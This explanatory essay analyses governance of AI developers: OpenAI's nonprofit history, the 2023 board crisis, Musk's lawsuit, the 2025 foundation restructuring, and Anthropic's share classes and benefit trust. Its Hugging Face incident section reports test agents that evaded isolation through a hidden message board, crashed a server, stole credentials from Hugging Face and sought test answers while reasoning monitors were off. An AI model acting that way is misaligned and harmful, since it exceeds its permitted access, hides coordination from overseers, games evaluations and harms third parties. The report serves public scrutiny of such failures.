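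The longer extracts are less helpful to OpenAI on honesty. Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI says Musk had asked for a commitment to the nonprofit, and that Brockman and Sutskever refused because they thought accepting and then changing course would be deceptive. OpenAI also says that when the founders discussed succession, Musk talked about his children controlling AGI. An owner's children can inherit shares in a company, but not a seat on a nonprofit board.

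Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately. Sutskever didn't want Tesla to be the only strategy, and he and Brockman had already pointed out that Tesla had a duty to its shareholders. In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, an idea Musk first supported and then rejected. He resigned in February, and that December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

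### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

OpenAI could not find donors on that scale. Brockman had reported in January 2018 that people were willing to donate but that there was a "very large appetite" to invest. Investors expect a return, which a nonprofit can't pay.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit and limited what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Few investments return that much, so the limit would restrain investors only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which the founders thought AGI might make possible. According to a 2022 text message that OpenAI published, the structure also let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it.

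Murray and Andhov recount that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion over time. Microsoft also supplied the computers. Until then OpenAI had used Google's, although its founders had set it up to compete with Google. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to switch to Microsoft. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained a licence to its technology. It did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board, which kept the right to decide when OpenAI had built AGI. The licence would not cover AGI.

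The formal answers to the four questions in November 2023 were as follows.

| Question | Formal answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides what the AI is used for? | The nonprofit's board, through the company it controlled |
| Who gets access to it? | Customers who accepted the company's terms, and Microsoft under its licence |
| Who can inspect it? | The board, and state attorneys general in their role as supervisors of charities |
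| Who can remove the people in charge? | A majority of the board |

Microsoft appears only once in the table, as a licensee. But OpenAI could not train its next model without Microsoft's computers, and no other company had agreed to provide them.

OpenAI had already begun to restrict access to its language models. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the model. Murray and Andhov think the "open" in the company's name began to mean something else at this point. They also think the company had become the real decision-maker, with the nonprofit in charge only formally. The need for revenue probably contributed to the restrictions, but OpenAI also cited the risk of misuse when it held GPT-2 back, and a well-funded nonprofit might have done the same.

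### November 2023, day by day

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used that power to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair of the board. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

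On Saturday a senior executive told staff that Altman had not been dismissed for wrongdoing or because of a problem with safety or finances. Investors pressed for his return, and the directors began discussing it with him, but they still gave no details of what he had done.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

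By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, threatening to join the new group at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They also accused the directors of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

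Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board clearly had the right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though it didn't think Altman's conduct required his removal. But the dismissal could last only if OpenAI kept operating, which required both its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the directors had secured neither before they acted.

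Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism built to hold OpenAI to its mission. The staff had a financial interest in the outcome, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Microsoft's offer also made their threat to leave much easier to carry out. Without it, they would have had to look for jobs at several companies, few of which had comparable computers. Microsoft's licence would also have let the new group continue from OpenAI's existing models.

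The board's conduct is another possible explanation. The directors asked several hundred people to accept the loss of their chief executive without telling them why. Later testimony suggests that the directors had reasons they could have given. The Next Web reports that Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman. Murati testified that Altman had sowed distrust among senior executives and deceived some of them, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she feared that the company would fall apart.

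A better explanation might not have been enough, since Murati knew more about Altman's behaviour than most of the staff did and still preferred to keep him. We can't tell from one episode how much of the defeat was due to poor preparation and how much to dependence on Microsoft. A board that had prepared better might have kept more of its staff, but it would still have needed Microsoft to keep supplying the computers.

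The directors could also have let the staff leave. A nonprofit board has no shareholders to protect, so it may be entitled to let its company fail if it thinks that serves the mission. In 2023 this would have achieved little, because the same people would have built the same kind of AI at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

Musk's 2017 remark about the ability to leave proved right, at least for a developer with strong competitors. Sutskever and Brockman had been thinking about a company close to AGI, where their argument may still hold. If OpenAI had owned a dominant system that nobody else could use, employees who left would have lost the chance to work on it, so their threat to resign would have been weaker. That might have helped the board, or it might equally have helped a chief executive who controlled the system and refused to go, since he would have needed fewer employees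 to keep it running.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk founded a competing developer, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. By the time the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he had dropped his fraud claims. His two remaining claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust (accepting donations for one purpose and using them for another) and unjust enrichment (making money at the charity's expense). Microsoft faced only a claim of aiding and abetting the breach, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing.

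Musk asked the court to award the nonprofit up to $150 billion, undo the for-profit structure, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The board had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. At a hearing in January, she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The Next Web reports that she cited Brockman's journal in her ruling later that month.

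Much of the evidence concerned who should control AGI. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control it, however good that person's intentions. OpenAI argued that Musk sued because he couldn't have that control himself. Its lawyers could point to his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which, according to AI Law Wiki, may have undermined his claim to be defending a charity. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

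Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that the nonprofit was in charge in name only. He said it had hired employees just a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He answered the point that the nonprofit had become rich by saying that a bank robber who takes a million dollars can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

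The jury never reached these arguments. On 18 May 2026 its nine members took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

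*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk had three years to sue. He testified that he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the for-profit company and Microsoft's first investment had been public knowledge since 2019. A donor who wants to enforce a charity's purpose may therefore have to sue at the first sign of change, when there is still little harm to show a court.

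Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. There was no sign of a ruling on an appeal by late November 2026, and *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recalled the May defeat that month without mentioning one. The article covers a separate suit in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple has already settled, but a Texas jury will hear the case in March 2027.

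The verdict left open whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, whether they had breached it, and whether a donor may bring such a case at all. On the conventional view, only state authorities can enforce a charity's purpose. Musk's lawyers argued that he could sue because OpenAI had asked him for his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, but he and Delaware's attorney general had negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before it restructured in October 2025.

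## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that controls a company

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, proposed in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI had a strong reason to restructure because of the terms on which investors had put in $6.6 billion late that year. According to The Fletcher School, the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more traditional company with no cap on profits.

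The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to drop that plan. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a large shareholder in the new company. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing.

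### Who owns the company and who appoints its board

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26 per cent of the company at closing, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and current and former staff and other investors owned 47 per cent. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

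The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, that only it holds. Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the holder of Class N appoints every director of the company and can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. The foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, so Fortune (2026) confuses ownership with decision rights when it describes the foundation as having "ceded 74% control".

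The other shareholders have one way to resist. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, which opposes the restructuring, points to a clause in the company's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on shareholdings when the restructuring closed, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would require the support of 90 per cent of the remaining shares, which the other investors could not reach without Microsoft. The foundation would then appoint the replacement, so investors could not install their own candidate.

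The foundation could also give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's own board.

### What the attorneys general obtained

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation. They may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as lobbying, they may weigh profit as usual.

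The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases its models. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right". The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the directors' papers.

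Bonta's office can meet members of a foundation committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California, and it must pay for any experts he hires to examine the proposal. Jennings obtained similar commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Neither official has a veto, so if Bonta objected to a proposal, he would have 21 days to persuade OpenAI or a judge to stop it.

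The nonprofit also lost its sole authority over AGI and its right to profits above the investors' cap. Both would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI built a dominant system. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI, and investors' returns have no limit.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. This older promise is now weaker. The company has adopted the charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

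### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model, the safety committee thinks it would help criminals break into hospital computers, and investors want it on sale before a competitor's model.

The committee acts first because the company needs its approval. It can ask for more tests, demand safeguards or stop the release. The chief executive can argue and bring new evidence but has no right to overrule the committee. The mission-only rule also binds the company's directors, so they can't side with investors on the ground that delay will cost billions.

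The investors' best argument would be that the objection has nothing to do with safety or security, which might work if the committee were really worried about unemployment, for example. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or how it defines those terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends. Investors could also try to remove some of the company's directors, but the committee belongs to the foundation, where shareholders have no vote.

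They would probably do better to lobby the foundation's full board. The board defined the committee's authority in a September 2024 resolution and could presumably amend it, since the memorandum requires advance notice to Bonta of any material change. The foundation's directors have a duty to the mission, so they could not lawfully weaken the committee to enrich shareholders. But most of them are also directors of the company, and they would be the ones judging whether that was their motive.

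If the company released the model anyway, the foundation could replace its directors at once. Several parties could also go to court.

| Who could sue | Over what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation | Breach of the contract that gives its committee the approval right | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| California's attorney general | Breach of the memorandum, or a failure by foundation directors to serve the mission | He has to learn what happened inside the company |
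| Delaware's attorney general | Breach of OpenAI's commitments to Delaware, or the same failure by foundation directors | The same |
| Shareholders | Directors who put returns ahead of the mission | Delaware law requires 2 per cent of the shares, worth about $10 billion at the 2025 valuation |

The table leaves out members of the public because the attorneys general act for them. The two officials are therefore especially important in the opposite case, where the committee approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons and neither the foundation nor the investors want to complain.

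### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the safety committee, and he also became a non-voting observer at the company. The foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

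Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He will stay out of the government center's work on OpenAI and its evaluations of any developer's models.

Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI had to have a second director who served only the foundation, and he was appointed about six weeks before that deadline. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which might suggest moving someone off the company's board. OpenAI appointed a new person instead, and even its critics accept that this met the condition.

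The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which some of those critics mark the first year of the deal, calls the appointment the bare minimum and the overlap between the boards a structural conflict of interest. It cites the same campaigners' May 2026 letter to Bonta, which points to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of AI-sceptical groups. According to Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, the coalition was then asking Bonta to investigate OpenAI's dealings with the chip maker Cerebras.

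It also lists personal conflicts of interest. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs one of OpenAI's business partners. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board but lets that board decide whose outside interests disqualify them as independent.

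OpenAI says the overlap between the foundation's and the company's boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success together. A foundation board that knew little about the company would struggle to supervise it. But Kolter, a foundation director, gets the same information as the company's directors without being one of them, so OpenAI could have given other foundation directors the same arrangement.

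Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), in an otherwise critical update that September, counted this as encouraging evidence. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, or why. The two accepted delays are better evidence that the committee works than any clause in the memorandum, but they don't show what would happen if the company resisted.

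### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. The attack therefore tested the foundation's supervision of work inside OpenAI, where the power to halt releases is of little use.

Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's reports and news coverage:

- **12 May:** AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using an improvised message board to communicate. Some staff noticed agents doing this during May but did not grasp its importance.
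- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
- **Later in July:** About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stole internal credentials and copied private code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.
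- **21 July:** OpenAI announced its part in the incident.

OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had accessed five customer datasets.

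Formally, the safety committee's authority covered all of this, since it oversees development as well as release. The decisions to carry on in June and to resume in July were both about safety and security, so the mission-only rule should have applied to any director who considered them. The campaigners found no public evidence that the committee heard about either decision, and no sign that the foundation had any staff of its own to supervise the company. Part-time directors can veto a release the company brings to them, but they can't easily notice a decision an engineering team makes over a weekend.

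Under the memorandum, the company must supply any further staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. Taylor described the roles differently at the Musk trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

It would be unfair to blame the incident on the hybrid structure alone, because models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this, although it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The comparison suggests that foundation control gave the public little extra protection in this case, but not that an ordinary investor-owned company would have done better.

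OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. It also paused some training and testing of Astra, its next major model, and on 18 August promised new safeguards and slower training. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. By mid-September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, was accusing OpenAI of releasing Astra without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

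### The inquiries and California's lawsuit

State officials who had no part in the 2025 agreement were the first to act publicly. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

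Bonta announced his own investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company, and accuses them of testing models they knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 cases. Bonta wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's unfair competition law.

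No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

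Bonta bases his claims on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally, so he could have brought much the same case against a developer that no foundation controls. His complaint also casts doubt on how much he can learn about OpenAI through the memorandum. The memorandum entitles him to regular meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but he says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. He also accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

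When the restructuring closed, Bonta had defended it in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions he had obtained would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their proper purpose and put safety first. Jennings said both officials would hold the company to its responsibilities. The lawsuit is consistent with that promise, though it suggests that Bonta no longer trusts the company to put safety first without a court order.

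### $167 billion in shares, $41 million in grants

At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in company shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, about $167 billion in total. It gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

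That ratio exaggerates the problem, because the foundation received its new stake only in late October and its shares don't trade on an exchange. It has since announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year and has promised $25 billion without a date. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets annually, or more than $8 billion on a holding of this size. That rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's foundation, but Not For Private Gain describes the slow pace as odd for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon.

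The size of the holding affects the foundation's judgement as well as its giving. Almost all its wealth depends on one company, and the warrant pays out only if that company's shares rise more than tenfold. If the safety committee delays an important model, it may reduce the money available for the foundation's work on disease. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias the committee towards speed. Selling shares to pay for grants would reduce the conflict without endangering Class N control, but it would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

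### The planned stock listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In early November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). It had not listed by early December.

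A listing would make OpenAI less dependent on any single sponsor, since it could raise money from thousands of shareholders. More of them could also sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, because Delaware law lowers the minimum stake for such a suit to $2 million of stock when a PBC is listed. But new shares would dilute the foundation's 26 per cent stake, and a falling share price would give directors a daily reason to worry about delays.

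Campaigners want Bonta to act before then. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asks him to commission an independent valuation of the foundation's assets and to review whether its board is independent enough. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. The memorandum will stay in force unless both sides agree to end it, but it doesn't stop the foundation from surrendering its special stock to satisfy new investors. The foundation's eleven directors would make that decision, and Bonta would get 21 days' notice.

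## Anthropic: founders, a trust and public shareholders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached the stock market before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling for $83 each. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the offering consisted of 980 million shares and that press estimates valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. On those figures, the buyers got roughly 5 per cent of the company, but almost no control over it.

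Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) and was never a charity. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' returns on every question, whereas OpenAI's directors have to disregard them on questions of safety and security.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out five classes of stock, of which only Class A was for sale.

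| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Most shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
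| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F is a special voting share, meaning its control rights are out of proportion to the money behind it. Founder LLC holds it, and the LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. The members decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

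The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote stays the same however much new stock Anthropic issues, and it doesn't depend on their wealth. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they all do so, the seven will own about 2 per cent of the company and still outvote everyone else. Giving stock away also doesn't always mean giving up its votes, since two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes on their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

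### Who fills the seven board seats

The trust is a separate body with seats for five trustees. Its single share is supposed to let it choose most of the board, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts four of the seven directors as the trust's. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an important limit on the fourth.

On her account, the trust elects three directors by itself, and ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq usually wants independent directors on such a committee. It exempts companies in which one holder controls the board, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according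 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

So neither the founders nor the trust can fill a majority of the seats alone. The seventh director has to be acceptable to both at the start, but could later side with either and be hard to remove.

An empty board seat might help the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author, reports that in October one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May and the company's charter let the chief executive break tied votes. If a similar rule still applied, a long disagreement over the seventh director would leave three directors on each side and Dario Amodei with the deciding vote.

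### Three disputed votes

Suppose large investors want Anthropic to pay half its profits as dividends instead of spending them on research. They propose a charter amendment requiring this, and every outside shareholder supports it.

If the founders oppose the amendment, it fails by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The outside shareholders have somewhat less than 49.9 per cent, because the founders also hold Class A shares. Anthropic warns buyers in the S-1 that they generally can't change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

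Outside shareholders decide the vote only when no majority of the founders can agree. The Class F share then splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. If 60 per cent of Class A favoured the dividend, 60 per cent of the founders' votes would also go in favour, and the amendment would pass.

Suppose the founders like the dividend but the trust opposes it. The trust's share has no vote on it, so the shareholders would approve it. The trust's best chance to block it comes earlier, because Delaware law requires a company's directors to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. If the trust's three directors voted against the founders' three, the seventh director would decide. The trust could replace any of its own three who seemed likely to support the amendment, but it couldn't replace the seventh without the committee's consent.

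In the last case, the founders and staff want to cut the trust's powers, perhaps so that it elects two directors instead of a majority. The founders couldn't do this with Class F alone. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that weakens it, so the trust could refuse. The charter in force before the listing also required the trust's consent to turn its share into ordinary stock. From this, loops inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust's own agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

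The founders and staff together would probably win a dispute with the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They would use the special override, in which the employees' Class E stock counts, rather than the founders' ordinary majority. How difficult that is depends on how large a majority of the staff must agree. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to consent.

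The staff are an unusual choice for this role. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave for Microsoft, though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees do have a vote, but Rijo notes that they lose it if they join a competitor. Those who left for a competitor in protest would have no say if the founders tried to weaken the trust. Those who stayed would work for the founders, and many would own stock that rises with the company's profits. But many people join Anthropic because they care about its stated purpose, and they may know more than the trustees about whether the company is following it. If the founders couldn't persuade the staff, the trust would keep its powers.

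### When founder control ends

Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only four left, two of the remaining three could hold control by directing 50.1 per cent of the vote.

Afterwards, Class A shareholders would decide ordinary resolutions and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have moved to annual elections.

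The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. This would be a considerable change, because the founders know how the models work and deal with the company every day, while the trustees have other careers and would have to rely on directors and managers chosen mostly by the founders.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. According to KSL, if someone not committed to the mission acquired the share, the company's rules would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most of those directors.

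### How the trust differs from a nonprofit parent

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation both exist to hold a company to a public purpose.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The trustees, for one-year terms | The foundation's own board |
| Stake in the company | None beyond a share with no claim on profits | 26% when the restructuring closed, plus a right to more |
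| Company directors it appoints | Three alone, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent | All of them |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | None | Nine of eleven |
| Power to stop a release | Only through the directors it elects | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Public officials with agreed rights to information | None | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

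The trust is more independent than OpenAI's foundation. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, Lichtenberg reports, and none of them runs the company. The trust also would not lose money if a model were delayed, as OpenAI's foundation would. But because its share pays no dividends, the share gives the trust no money to hire its own investigators.

The founders' role in choosing the trustees makes the trustees' independence less certain. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped select the first ones. He thought this might preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Existing trustees choose later ones, and terms last only a year, so a trustee who annoyed the others could soon lose the seat.

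In October four of the trust's five seats were filled: by Neil Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair, since none of the four became known for work on AI safety.

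The trust is also further from the company's decisions than OpenAI's foundation is. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's S-1, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company and help choose its directors. The directors supervise the managers, who decide how to train, price and release Claude. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Frazier had seen no explicit rule that managers must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Before the listing, loops found, Anthropic had to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, but no right to block the transfer. In practice the company's managers make such choices, as they did when they limited access to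 Claude Mythos, its strongest model.

Outsiders have little power to make trustees do their duty. Under the terms that lawyers for Anthropic described in 2023, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders with a large and long-held stake. Both have more reason to complain if the trustees are too strict than if they are too lenient. Because Anthropic was never a charity, it had no conversion for an attorney general to review, and no official could demand conditions like those OpenAI accepted.

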